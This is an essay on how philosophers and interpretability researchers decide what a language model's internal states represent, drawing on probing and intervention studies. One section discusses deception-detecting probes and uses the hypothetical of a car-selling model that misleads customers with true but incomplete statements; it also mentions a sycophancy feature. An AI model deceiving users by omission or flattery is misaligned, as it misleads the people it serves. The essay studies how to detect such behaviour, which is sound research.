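In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but up to 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. When they withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games from training, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so it can't have been looking up its answers as Block's conversation machine does.

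They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, but slightly more complex two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. That figure is hard to interpret without a control, because the moves so far determine the state of the board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle compute it from any internal record of the moves.

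Neel Nanda and colleagues made this explanation much less likely by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The probes were almost always right. To see why the old labels had caused trouble, suppose one internal number is positive when the disc on a square is mine and negative when it is yours. A black disc makes the number positive on black's turn and negative on white's, so the number has no consistent relationship to "black" that a linear probe could detect.

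Both teams also changed the model's internal activity to alter its record of a square, for example by shifting the activity from the "yours" direction towards the "mine" direction, and then let the model continue. The model made moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz repeat Li's comparison with a crow that listens at a window while two people call out their moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves itself, and the players find seeds on its perch arranged like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

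Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another and form a rough grid. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that the model uses the grid, and some of the pattern may come from the probing method. Li's team had seen a fainter version of it even with probes trained on random combinations of the moves.

The model does not always depend on its record of the board. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often selects a move before it has finished computing the state of the board.

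It is less clear what the record is about. Li's team trained one version of the model on games that a computer had generated at random. No discs were involved, so that version's states can hardly be about particular discs. They seem to be about positions in the game's abstract structure, and in this respect Othello is more like prime numbers than like dogs. Even then, we have to choose between "mine" and "black", since a complex enough probe can read either from the same activity. "Mine" is the better label if a state's content is whatever later stages of the model can most easily read from it. That assumption about content is sensible, but the probing experiments did not test it.

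### Three criteria for representation

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it | Result for the Othello model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property | Train small probes and try them on new inputs | Linear probes read almost every square correctly |
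| Use | The system uses that information to perform its task | Change the information and see whether the output changes to match | Its moves suit the edited board |
| Misrepresentation | The activity could represent the property wrongly | Find or create a mismatch between the state and the facts | After an edit, it plays as if a disc belonged to the other player |

Editing a state to test whether a model uses it can give misleading results in two ways. If the edit has no effect, the model may still have been using the state, because it may have another way of getting the same result. Yetman compares this to a house that is struck by lightning during a kitchen fire and would have burned down even without the lightning. The edit may also disturb something besides its target, so Harding recommends checking that probes for other properties still work afterward.

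Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third. Harding included it because accurate representations are supposed to explain success and inaccurate ones failure. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well by keeping to them. Accuracy by itself therefore doesn't explain success.

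These examples show that success also depends on how a system uses its map, but they don't show that something could be a map without being capable of error. The map with the wrong side streets is a good example of misrepresentation. The criterion requires only that error be possible, and Yetman's argument does not refute that requirement. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a better way to understand the requirement, which is that any adequate theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, though the possibility of misrepresentation does not help determine what a state represents.

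Yetman also disagrees with Harding on a point that matters more for concepts. Harding's criteria concern one task at a time, so a state might represent a property for one task and not for another. Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. If a concept is a component that a thinker can reuse, a state that matters in only one task is a poor candidate for a concept. Yetman concludes that some language models have representations, but leaves open whether any of these are concepts.

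### An error that a better description removes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, found that a state's role in a mechanism settles its content only in combination with other factors. They discuss a harder version of the same-different tasks that psychologists give to animals. The subject sees two pairs of items and must judge whether the pairs have the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces have the same relation, because the items match within each pair. So do a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither pair matches.

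A simple procedure solves the task in three steps:

1. Check whether the first two items are the same.
2. Check whether the last two items are the same.
3. Check whether these two results are the same.

Geiger and colleagues report that a neural network trained on the task follows this procedure. The network stores the result of each step across a group of artificial neurons rather than in a single one, and researchers can find these results by describing the group's activity along different directions. Changing the state that holds the result of the second step changes the network's answer as the procedure predicts. It is natural to say that this state represents whether the last two items are the same.

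Suppose that another network follows the procedure except on one pair of faces. The faces differ, but the state takes the value it normally has when they match, and the network gives the wrong answer. We want to say that it misrepresented the faces as the same. But we could instead describe the network as following a slightly different procedure, whose second step checks whether the items are the same or are this particular pair. This description predicts everything that happens inside the network, including the effects of interventions, and under it the state was correct. So the disjunction problem arises again, even though we know the whole mechanism.

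Geiger and colleagues recognize that to describe the network as mistaken, we must sometimes prefer a less accurate description of it. They suggest two possible reasons. The simpler description may better predict new cases, or the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason is close to Buckner's proposal about apes. We could keep training the network to see whether the odd response disappeared, but that would help only if we already thought the direction of learning mattered to content.

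### A circuit for animacy

Some concepts, such as animacy (being alive, sentient or able to act intentionally), are harder to find in a model because no particular word marks them. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied animacy with unfinished sentences. "The victim was examined by the" calls for an animate noun such as "doctor", while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for an inanimate one such as "light".

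They tested four models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen 3 4B, on 9,532 pairs of such sentences. For each sentence, they compared the model's average score for more than 400 words for people with its average score for a similar number of words for inanimate things. The models scored the right kind of word higher on average for both sentences in 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers used only these pairs to look for the parts of each model responsible.

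They ran a model on the "blinded" sentence, but replaced the activity on selected internal connections with the activity from the "examined" sentence. They then measured how much of the difference between the two sentences this restored:

faithfulness = (patched − blinded) / (examined − blinded)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers words for people. If the preference was 2 for the "examined" sentence and −2 for the "blinded" one, and replacing the activity raised the −2 to 1.4, the faithfulness would be 3.4/4, or 85%. The researchers looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that reached 85%. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Three searches with different samples of sentences found largely the same connections.

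This is good evidence that each model has a mechanism that affects which kind of noun it predicts, but weaker evidence that the mechanism represents animacy. All the animate nouns were words for people, because the study contrasted intentional agents with inanimate causes. The mechanism might therefore represent "person" rather than "animate". It might also represent a fact about language, such as "verb that usually has a person as its agent", since the two sentences in each pair differed only in the verb. Sentences such as "The postman was bitten by the" would help to separate "animate" from "person", since the likely next noun, "dog", is animate but doesn't refer to a person.

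Punzo and colleagues tested the circuits on related tasks and found that they transferred unevenly across tasks and models, so they don't claim to have found a universal circuit for animacy. Their results support the claim that the models use a distinction related to animacy to complete certain sentences. To attribute a concept of animacy to the models, we would want the same component to work in other tasks too.

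### Single units and human concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. Freiesleben doubts that single units usually meet these conditions.

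The evidence comes mostly from programs that classify images. In one influential study, researchers compared the areas of a picture that activated a unit with the areas where people had marked something such as an aeroplane. They counted a unit as matching a concept if the overlap was above 4%, and even in the best examples shown, the overlap was at most 30%. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". In a later study, removing units reduced the network's performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

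Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, which they may store across many units. But they also seem to learn categories that people don't use. Adding invisible noise to a picture of a panda can make a program classify it as a gibbon. A program may also recognise sweaters by details of texture that people ignore but that reliably indicate sweaters in ordinary photographs.

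More recent work on language models looks for directions in the activity of many units at once, which avoids the problem with single units. Anthropic found the state for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at any moment. Just under half of the 34 million seemed to correspond to something a person could name, although the names came from Claude.

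The bridge state responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. Its strongest responses were all to the Golden Gate Bridge, so "bridge" and "famous landmark" are too broad as labels for it. When researchers fixed the state at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The state therefore seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, at least approximately.

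The state also responded weakly to some other bridges. Chalmers takes this as a sign that the representation is fragile, but Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the strength of a response may reflect how much the input suggests the Golden Gate Bridge. If so, a weak response to another bridge need not be a mistake. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks very much like the Golden Gate Bridge. If a photograph of it produced a strong response, we would again have to decide whether the model had made a mistake or had a state for bridges with that appearance.

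### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz connect each of their three kinds of understanding with a type of mechanism. Conceptual understanding requires an internal state like the one for the bridge. Understanding the state of the world requires links between such internal states. A model may have learned to activate its San Francisco state when the bridge state is active, or it may update its links as things change, as the Othello model does. In principled understanding, a procedure replaces a collection of memorised facts.

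In 2022, researchers altered the language model GPT-J so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers notes that it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would use the same concepts in both sentences. The model seems to have learned a link that works in only one direction, which falls short of the free recombination of concepts that Evans required.

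The best example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113 numbers, much as we add hours on a clock. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first, the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

Researchers found that a network trained to add modulo 113 had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn and 71 becomes 71/113. Together they make one full turn and 13/113 of another, which ends at 13. The network does this on several circles at different speeds, because a single circle gives nearly the same score to 12, 13 and 14. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. This is strong evidence that the network follows a rule for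 addition, but it doesn't show that the network can use numbers for anything else.

Larger models often combine several methods. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude estimates that the answer is near 92, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two results to get 95. Mechanisms may also compete. Researchers found one that correctly follows the form of an argument, but others that respond to the argument's subject matter can outweigh it. A model may then reject a valid argument because its premises sound absurd. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Finding one good mechanism therefore does not show that the model will rely on it next time.

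### A probe called a deception detector

Companies would like to use probes to find out when a model is deceiving its users, so it matters whether a probe detects what its label describes. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the training pictures, a probe meant to detect basketballs may detect orange instead.

Imagine that an experimenter asks a model a thousand factual questions twice. The experimenter first instructs the model to answer honestly, and it answers correctly. The experimenter then instructs it to mislead the user, and it answers falsely. A probe trained on the model's internal activity for half of the questions distinguishes the two conditions almost perfectly on the other half, and the experimenter calls the probe a deception detector.

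Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Lying is saying something one believes to be false. Both differ from merely saying something false, which people also do by mistake, in jokes and in fiction. In the experimenter's examples, deception, lying and false statements occur together, so the probe might be detecting any of them. Further tests can distinguish between them.

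| New case | "False statement" | "Told to mislead" | "Saying what the model represents as false" | "Trying to cause a false belief" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes an honest mistake about an obscure date | Signal | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| It is told to mislead but answers truthfully | No signal | Signal | No signal | No signal |
| It writes a story that says Paris is in Spain | Signal | No signal | Signal | No signal |
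| It misleads a user by saying only true things, without instructions to do so | No signal | No signal | No signal | Signal |

For the last case, suppose a model selling cars tells a customer that nobody has ever returned a certain car, without adding that nobody has ever bought one. To use this as a test, we need to know that the model was trying to mislead and had not just left something out. Chalmers points out that we can train and check a probe only when we know the right answers. The right answers are easy to find in Othello but not for a model's goals. It would help show that the model meant to mislead if it left out the fact when talking to customers but mentioned it to a colleague who already knew.

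Work on probes for truth shows why it is worth testing whether a probe detects a concept or only something correlated with it. In their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried this on the model LLaMA with statements on six subjects, and the probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time. But when they added negations, as in "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. A probe that responded to the familiar link between Paris and France would wrongly label that sentence true. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements, but probably not truth itself.

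Their criticism led to better experiments. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made new sets of statements and intervened on the states their probes found to check whether those states affected the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a state is more like a belief the more it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model as a belief would be. A deception detector that relies on the third column of the table needs criteria like these, because we have to identify the states that represent things as true before we can tell whether a model is contradicting them.

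Even if our probe passes every test in the table, it might still respond when the model reads a novel about a con man. That would be a flaw in a detector meant to respond only to the model's own deception, but it would be good evidence that the model has a concept of deception, since someone with that concept can also apply it to other people. Chalmers makes a related point about a state in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "sycophancy", or excessive flattery. A person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so a state that is active while a model flatters its user may be part of a habit rather than a concept.

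Interventions would rule out some further alternatives. If weakening the state made the model answer truthfully when told to mislead, the state would help produce false answers. But we would see the same result if the state only reversed whatever answer the model would otherwise have given. We could check whether weakening it also stopped the model from writing false lines in stories, and whether it stopped the model from misleading people with true statements.

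It will probably remain unclear whether the model is trying to make the user believe something false or only to make the user reply and act in a certain way, such as buying the car. A false belief usually leads to the same replies and actions, so a model could aim for these directly without representing beliefs. The dispute about what apes know of others' minds has the same form. We could look for a state that represents the user's beliefs and combines information from many sources, as Buckner suggests for the question of whether apes understand seeing. A sceptic could still say that this state represents a complicated pattern of likely behaviour instead.

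### Choosing a name for the state

Researchers can find out what a language model's states respond to, and how the rest of the model uses them, in far more detail than they can for a pigeon, but this has not made it easier to say which of the two determines a state's content. Chalmers traces probes to the principle that a state represents what it carries information about, and interventions to the principle that it represents what the system uses it for. Few philosophers think either principle is a complete theory of content. The information principle seems to work best for perception, while the use principle works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several contents possible.

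Williams and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into states. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad state or several narrower ones in the same activity, depending on the settings researchers choose. They think the best division may depend on whether we want to control, predict or explain a model.

Evidence from inside a model can therefore rule out some explanations of its behaviour, but it does not settle which concepts the model has. The Othello experiments, for example, make it unreasonable to say that the model only repeats memorised games. What researchers call an internal feature also matters in practice when two names lead to different predictions. A company that relies on a detector of false statements will miss the car seller who misleads buyers by saying only true things. If two names always lead to the same predictions, the company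 can use either, but someone who wants to know whether the model has a concept of deception still has to choose between them.
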